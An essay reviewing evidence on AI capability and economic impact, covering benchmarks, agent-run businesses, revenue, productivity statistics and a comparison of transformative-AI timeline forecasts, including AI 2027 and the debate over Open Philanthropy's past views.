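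RLI scores rose more than sixfold in under eight months, partly because of a better set-up that allowed up to 24 hours per project and used a second agent to criticise drafts. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, and Scale AI puts the median project's value at $200. If Fable 5 had spent the full budget on each project, each acceptable one would have cost about $950, against an average value of about $600, and someone would still have had to check which ones were acceptable. The true cost was lower because most projects finished under budget. Even so, AI's cost relative to a person's was far higher than on METR's software tasks, where Redwood Research found it was about 3%, according to Wiblin.

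METR's time horizon also doesn't carry over to this kind of work. On RLI, projects that take a professional longer are no harder for AI. Models can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

### Work without clear instructions

Wiblin is more worried about open-ended work. Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent manages two baristas over Slack and arranged the electricity and broadband. It also made up a floor plan for its outdoor seating application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000, though this isn't damning because plenty of people lose money on new cafés. The shop's agent handles daily operations fairly well but does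 hardly any long-term strategic planning.

On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of office work with thousands of messy files, even Fable 5 fully completed only about 3% of tasks. Wiblin points out that no existing test can show whether the gap between AI's performance on tidy work and on messy work is shrinking or growing.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI's performance on more than 6,000 job tasks. From over 60,000 evaluations, they found that AI improves continuously across a broad range of tasks instead of jumping ahead on a few. This makes it less likely that progress is confined to programming and mathematics. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the study provides little evidence about work such as running a café.

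Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and RLI to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. Even a perfect score would not settle that question, because most of a job may consist of finding out what the task is.

Test scores exaggerate what models can do at work, sometimes by a large factor, but they correctly show that models are improving. RLI and GDPval scores have risen steeply, and METR's later trial, though flawed, gave a better result for AI than its first trial.

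### Cotra's doubt about commercial use

In 2022, Cotra moved her dates for transformative AI earlier, but she also listed reasons for later dates. She was surprised that companies hadn't found more uses for language models that reliably added value beyond novelty. She thought that either the models were less impressive than they seemed or getting economic impact from a capable model was harder than she had believed. As examples of what was missing, she mentioned assistants that could write emails or do simple shopping, and coding assistants that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did.

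OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, with about 53% of the population using it within three years of its mass-market launch. Coding assistants took longer to spread, but by May 2026 they had helped raise Anthropic's annualized revenue to $47 billion.

Over the preceding five and a half months, Anthropic's revenue had grown at a pace that would multiply it by 85 in a year. Wiblin calculates that at this pace it would equal world GDP in early 2028, which is a good reason not to extrapolate. Growth has already slowed. Reuters, citing a source, put revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, which implies growth of between four- and sevenfold a year since May, still extraordinary for a company of this size.

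In late September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue was near $70 billion a year. If both figures are right, the two companies' combined revenue is just over 0.1% of gross world product. Revenue understates what users gain, since many pay nothing or would pay more than they do. Stanford HAI estimates this extra benefit to American consumers at $172 billion a year, or about 0.5% of US GDP. For comparison, one year of 30% growth would add over $30 trillion to the world economy.

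Cotra's suspicion that the models were mostly a novelty was therefore wrong. She also suggested that capable models might be hard to turn into economic impact, which remains a serious possibility.

### How firms use AI

In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If that continued, half of American firms would be using it by about 2030. The survey counts each firm equally, whatever its size, and a firm can report using AI without having changed much about how it works.

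In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and organisations change slowly, so even a very capable technology takes decades to spread through an economy. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories and reorganised the work. On this view, the fact that half the population has tried a chatbot is weak evidence of economic transformation.

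The usual reply is that firms could adopt AI as they would a new employee, without the rebuilding that a new motor requires. They already know how to hand work to people, so they could hand it to software that behaves like a person, provided the software can learn a job.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks language models can't learn on the job as people do. He tried using them to edit transcripts and pick out clips, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small mistakes and learning what his audience liked, but a model lost whatever it had learned when the session ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, then sending them away and giving written notes to the next one. He thought that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would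 disappear.

Dwarkesh was sceptical only about the next few years. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and he expected a very sudden change when it did, because every copy of a model could share what the others had learned.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the difference is one of degree. People learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning could do the same if models judged their own work more reliably and learned more from each attempt, both of which are improving. The events of late 2025 also count somewhat against Dwarkesh's view. Programmers suddenly found AI agents worth using for whole projects even though, as Wiblin notes, nobody had made visible progress on learning from experience. Better models were enough for well-specified tasks, though they may not be enough for a job.

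Governments could also prevent an economic transformation. To transform the economy, AI would probably have to make many of the decisions that managers now make, and voters may not allow that. Most countries already regulate nuclear power and human cloning tightly, and governments could restrict AI by regulating chip factories, which are few, expensive and easy to find.

### Output and jobs

If AI is going to raise output, the effect should appear first in programming. He et al. found that the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) doubled at one firm. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

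The first drop, from coding 2.8 times as fast to 30% more releases, is unsurprising if writing code was originally about 36% of the work and everything else takes as long as before. The missing downloads are more worrying for anyone who expects fast growth, because more programs add little to the economy if nobody wants them.

National statistics show even less sign of economic transformation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that US output per hour grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives a faster annualised rate for that quarter alone, but quarterly figures vary a lot, and the government had just revised the previous quarter's growth from 1.4% to 2.1%.

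That is slightly below the average of 2.2% a year since late 2019. This average is higher than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, but the newer period began three years before ChatGPT's release. Even if AI accounted for the whole difference, it would be adding 0.7 percentage points a year.

The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas of over 100,000 American job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. US employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people in a typical month, so this is roughly 1% of the total over six months. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not disclose that it caused others. Labour's share of output has fallen to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. One would expect this if machines were replacing people, but the share was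 falling long before language models existed.

Young workers are the most disputed case. In their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but they also found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Wu disagrees about young workers. Those occupations also went through a hiring boom and a rise in interest rates, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate. Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that other studies find no change in hours or wages among people who use AI.

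None of this would settle the question about growth, because a firm that replaces a junior employee with a slightly cheaper model cuts a job but adds almost nothing to output.

### Small gains, or late ones

The economist Daron Acemoglu put numbers on the sceptical view in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy, and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of these within ten years. On those tasks, AI would save about 27% of labour costs, or 14.4% of all costs. Multiplying gives the total gain in productivity:

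0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

That is about 0.7% over a whole decade.

His inputs look low now because they came from early experiments with much weaker models. But even if firms used AI for every one of those tasks at no cost, the same formula would give a gain of only about 11% over ten years, or 1% a year. Getting anywhere near 30% requires rejecting his list of tasks, not just his estimate of how well AI does them. Forecasters of transformative AI reject the list because they expect AI to do nearly everything, including the research that leads to new products, which his calculation leaves out.

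Some of them also expect the growth to come late. Applying Davidson's formula for research, 1/(1 − *x*), to the whole economy shows why.

| Share of tasks automated over ten years | Output after ten years | Growth from automation per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 0.5% |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2.3% |
| 50% | 2 times | 7% |
| 93% | 14 times | 30% |

On these assumptions, AI could take over half of all work in a decade without meeting Cotra's threshold. Under Davidson's most generous assumption about how far extra AI work can make up for scarce human work, AI would meet the threshold by taking over 58% of work instead of 93%. Either way, most of the acceleration comes after AI has taken over a large part of the economy.

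This argument is reasonable but convenient, because it lets someone expect 30% growth in 2036 despite 2% growth in 2026. It also weakens the case for early dates for economic transformation. If the last few per cent of tasks are the hardest to automate, as they were for self-driving cars, growth could stay ordinary for a long time after AI can do most jobs.

### Weighing mixed evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence like this with an earlier forecast. Take Karnofsky's 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the evidence since then is three times as likely if transformation comes by 2036 as it is if transformation doesn't. Then:

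new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 3 = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%. Lowering the 10% to 7% first, because several years have passed without transformative AI, gives 18%.

The ratio of three comes from Cotra's 2022 update, when her probability of transformative AI by 2036 had gone from 15% to 35%. Working backwards, she calculated that she must have treated what she had seen and thought about since 2020 as three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't.

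The two sides in this debate mostly accept the same facts and disagree about the ratio. Someone who thinks of AI as a normal technology can point out that railways and the internet also brought soaring investment and rapid adoption. Such a person might say that the test results and revenue of 2026 were 60% likely if transformation is coming by 2036 and 40% likely if it isn't, a ratio of only 1.5. Ordinary productivity growth, on the other hand, would seem quite surprising so close to an explosion. Someone who expects growth to come late sees almost nothing in the productivity figures, but thinks revenue growth this fast would be rare in a world where AI stalls. These illustrative ratios show how far apart that puts them:

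| | Ratio for test results and revenue | Ratio for ordinary productivity | Combined ratio | Chance by 2036, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 8% |
| Late growth | 3 | 0.95 | 2.85 | 24% |

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent once one knows whether transformation is coming, which is a roughly tolerable assumption here. Giving test scores, revenue and user numbers a ratio of three each would be a bad mistake, since all three rose largely because the models got better. Multiplying those ratios would raise a 10% probability of transformation to 75%.

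More data of the same sort won't resolve the disagreement, because both views are consistent with another doubling of Anthropic's revenue and another year of 2% productivity growth. The two sides differ more over whether AI can soon do an entire job in competition with people. Wiblin says he would change his mind considerably if the Andon Labs shops began to make a profit while competing with businesses that have human managers. Neither shop was close to profitability when he recorded his review in July 2026.

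## Forecasts of transformative AI made since 2022

In August 2022, Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier, she had given it a 50% chance by 2050.

These numbers imply a yearly chance of about 2% until 2030, 4.4% until 2036, 6.4% until 2040 and 2.2% in the decade after that. In Karnofsky's 2021 forecast, the yearly chance never exceeds 2.4%. One reader questioned the sharp peak in Cotra's numbers, which imply a 23% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2040 if it has not arrived by 2036. The reader doubted that anyone could know so precisely when progress would level off. Cotra later gave a milestone well short of transformative AI roughly a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032, about five times the probabilities her 2020 model had given for the same years.

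In 2023 Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI compared their forecasts of when AI could automate remote work. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years (2027), Cotra's was 13 (2036) and Erdil's was 40 (2063), so only Kokotajlo's can be checked soon. All three followed the field closely and could read the same papers.

### Forecasts by groups

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for four months, until the end of October. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. The organisers could not yet check forecasts for years as distant as 2060, so for distant questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting other careful forecasters' answers.

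The superforecasters' median year for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' was 2046. To count, a single system had to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play

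Debate narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' median estimates by 38%, but the spread among AI specialists grew by 35%. The superforecasters' agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, especially under a scoring rule that rewards guessing what others think.

Their answers also depended heavily on the question. In a survey after the tournament, without prizes or teams, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AI able to cheaply replace human labour, or change the world as profoundly, would exist by 2070. They gave a 3.8% chance that AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that such growth would happen for any reason by 2100. A longer period and more possible causes can't make an event less likely, so at least one of the two growth forecasts is a mistake.

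With the superforecasters' inputs and Cotra's original compute requirements, the biological anchors model gives about a 3% chance that anyone can afford enough computation for transformative AI by 2030, and 20% by 2050. Those inputs already look far too low. According to a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Grok 4's training run probably cost more than $100 million in 2025. The superforecasters also gave about a 5% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

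Forecasts on Metaculus, where anyone can register one, were much earlier when the tournament closed. The median was 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. The tournament's test fell between the two in difficulty, so Metaculus users expected AI to pass the strong test twenty years before the superforecasters expected it to pass the tournament's easier one. By July 2026, the median for the strong form had moved to October 2032. The median for the weak form was August 2028, almost the same as four years earlier.

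In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel when AGI would arrive. Its definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, but both figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI had arrived. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional median is later than 2050.

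*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of the panel's near-term predictions with the results. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and the first two rows of the table give his own forecasts, which were higher than most.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
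| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

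Every miss is in the same direction. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a forecaster could have done well by assuming that whatever the company heads promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

But most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The panel's definition of AGI covers every desk job, including the messy ones that benchmarks leave out, so a forecaster could have predicted far too low a score on FrontierMath and still be right about 2050. The panel's errors on benchmarks mainly show that it was slow to believe in a trend, which is a good reason to move its median earlier, though they don't show by how many years.

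### AI 2027 and the swing of 2025

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Lifland's own median for AGI was 2031 when the scenario came out. By July he had moved it to 2033, partly because the team had corrected its model.

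Other forecasters also lengthened their timelines that year. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, moved his median forecast for full automation of AI research from the start of 2032 to the start of 2034.

Forecasts had been moving later, but in early 2026 they moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI will reach Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had lowered their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively.

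New data explain only part of Kokotajlo's shift. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his date forward by a little over six months, about a third of the total shift. The new estimate is a judgement about what coding requires, and METR's chart can't confirm it.

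In August the team reduced its reliance on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially:

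months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which ends in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. If the current uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound because of METR's programming trial, the wait is 44 months and the date is spring 2030.

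The full model also allows for AI speeding up research and for changes in the growth of computation. A third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which he had not calculated in advance. He chose the inputs for each, however, so the agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before choosing his inputs, and he moved his final forecast later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes. He had made the same adjustment in 2025, when the model's median for a similar milestone was December 2028 and he forecast 2030.

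The team also compares *AI 2027* with actual events. In April it estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August it estimated 70–90%. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

These percentages are averages of very different measures. In September 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at around $65 billion a year, well ahead of the $38 billion that the scenario gave its leading company. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. A critic pointed out that in an earlier grading, uplift had reached only 17% of its predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction were raising the average. Part of the shortfall arose because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the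 scenario began. The uplift figure is still more informative about AI research than the average is.

### The updates of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts again. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the team, the chance of such a large speedup by November had been less than 4%. That estimate put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

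All of the team's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, their term for AI that is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028.

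They reached the date for the AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending what staff report about their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of how much work AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
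| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method starts with thousands of simulated futures, drops those in which AI isn't speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and takes the date from the rest. Lifland and colleagues also tried keeping only futures with a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, and the date moved later. Filtering is a normal way to update a model, but here it discards nearly all the simulated futures and bases the forecast on the few that remain. If 80% of a 1.3-fold acceleration is due to AI, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.2-fold, no more than the team assumed for May. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of that size.

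Most of the rows are closer to different readings of the same evidence than to independent estimates. They rely on a single company's records over a period of months, and outsiders can't inspect much of that material. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on her 2020 report, gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year at the current pace, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). He cited METR's estimate and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had recently produced. Christiano, who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, called for companies to halt some of their work on capabilities.

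Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these updates but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought people should have updated their forecasts months earlier, since METR had largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about themselves. On this view, part of November's shift was a late response to the companies' own claims.

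### Why the same data give different decades

The next table puts each milestone beside its date. Except in the last row, the date is a median.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Milestone | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, August 2022 | Economic growth about ten times faster | 2040 |
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | One system passes the tournament's four tests | 2060 |
| Experts in the same tournament | The same | 2046 |
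| Metaculus, October 2022 | Strong AGI, a harder version of those tests | 2040 |
| Kokotajlo, 2023 | AI can automate remote work | 2027 |
| Cotra, 2023 | The same | 2036 |
| Erdil, 2023 | The same | 2063 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI fully automates AI research | 2034 |
| Matthew Barnett, December 2025 | Economic growth about ten times faster | about 2045 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
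| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every desk job | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Strong AGI | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 |

A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher without having PASTA, because AI research mostly needs chips, while biology and materials science need laboratories. Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 therefore reflects different milestones rather than disagreement. The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. Until August, its forecasters had not settled whether to allow for governments slowing development.

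In the 2023 exchange, three people gave dates spanning 36 years for the same milestone, so differing definitions can't explain the gap. They disagreed partly about whether to trust a trend. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the earlier rate. He often forecast a rate halfway between the two, but progress continued at the faster one.

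Forecasts also depend on which trend one extends. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's. Naam found a much larger gap at 80% reliability, a factor of 33 for OpenAI.

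If the horizon starts 33 times lower, it needs about five more doublings to reach the same level. At four months each, that delays a forecast by only 20 months. Naam's data support a delay of decades only if the horizon on real work is also growing much more slowly. There is some evidence of this in his 80% figures, but not in OpenAI's 50% figures.

Forecasters also disagree about how much AI research can speed itself up. Christiano thinks this feedback loop could lead to superintelligence within months. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project allows for a much wider range of times between an Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In a quarter of his simulations, he imposes a minimum of six months in case some steps can't be hurried. He also caps the transition at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, each with equal probability. Forecasters who agree on when AI will automate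 coding could therefore still differ by a decade on when Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive.

Forecasts of economic milestones also need to allow time for adoption. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. Because AI has spread faster so far, the essay suggests ten years as a naive median. Someone who expected Top-Expert-Dominating AI at the end of 2027 could therefore reasonably expect most of the economy to be using it by about 2037. AI might shorten the delay by managing its own introduction.

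Barnett's forecast of about 2045 shows how much the economic definition can matter. He pointed out that most economists consider even 6% annual growth implausible this century, but he still thought Cotra's original median of 2050 reasonable for that outcome. Her definition assumes that people use the AI wherever it is profitable. This rules out delays caused by reluctance alone, but not delays from building factories and power stations.

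Astral Codex Ten put the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect the present approach to fail. The 2026 panel's median is just outside that range, so the range describes people who write about AI timelines better than it describes experts in general.

### The argument over Open Philanthropy

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted in December, Yudkowsky (2025) asked for evidence against a claim he had been making in private, that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around Oxford had held badly mistaken views about AI. He said these views included a median estimate of thirty years until AGI and a less than 10% chance of utter ruin from AI. He believed that they had controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of better ones. He wrote that its staff had told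 him in person that Cotra's report and one by Carlsmith on AI risk represented the outlook behind its grants.

He wanted to know whether anyone who expected transformative AI sooner and feared it more had directed substantial money or publicity before ChatGPT's release. He was not interested in whether the organisation had tolerated dissent.

The fullest defence came from a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded. In the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, the researcher agreed that it was fair to attribute to Open Philanthropy, around 2020, a median of about thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin. But the researcher said these numbers made little difference to technical grants, because staff thought they could do more good if AI came soon and planned for that case. The researcher also said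 that a staff member had once refused to share their own beliefs, for fear that grantees would adapt to them.

Another commenter thought that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier dates and higher risk than Yudkowsky's figures. Someone who had helped build Davidson's model of AI speeding up its own development said that a working spreadsheet existed by December 2021. The final report came out two months after ChatGPT, but it was nearly complete before ChatGPT's release, so Open Philanthropy hadn't commissioned it in response to ChatGPT.

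The charge against Oxford is weaker. Toby Ord, a philosopher there, reported that in 2017 eight staff of the Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve for AGI. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, sixteen years earlier than the median in Cotra's 2020 report. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AGI sooner than she forecast.

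Yudkowsky granted that the staff had been earnest, but he thought they had not seen how hard it is to keep one's beliefs free of what pleases funders and friends. A commenter argued that the superforecasters of 2022 could hardly have been leaning towards Open Philanthropy's views, since they had been far more sceptical of fast progress than it was, and that the wider world had underestimated AI. Yudkowsky answered that a funder can also invite disagreement that suits it. By his account, Open Philanthropy's contest for essays that might change its views gave all the prize money to arguments that AI would arrive later and pose less risk. He suggested that the superforecasters might have picked up a similar signal.

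Others questioned Yudkowsky's own record. In 2017 he had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and one commenter didn't think it was obvious that Cotra's dates had aged worse than his. Yudkowsky answered that admitting ignorance is better than publishing a detailed wrong answer, and that he had said in which direction Cotra was wrong only because people insisted.

The two sides largely agree on what the organisation believed but disagree about whether it mattered. The replies' evidence on the second point is mostly recollection. A list of grants made before late 2022, with the reasons staff gave at the time, would be much better evidence.

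In the exchange, Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to a value he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should pretend that the intuition didn't come first if the same method could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that they still played a central role.
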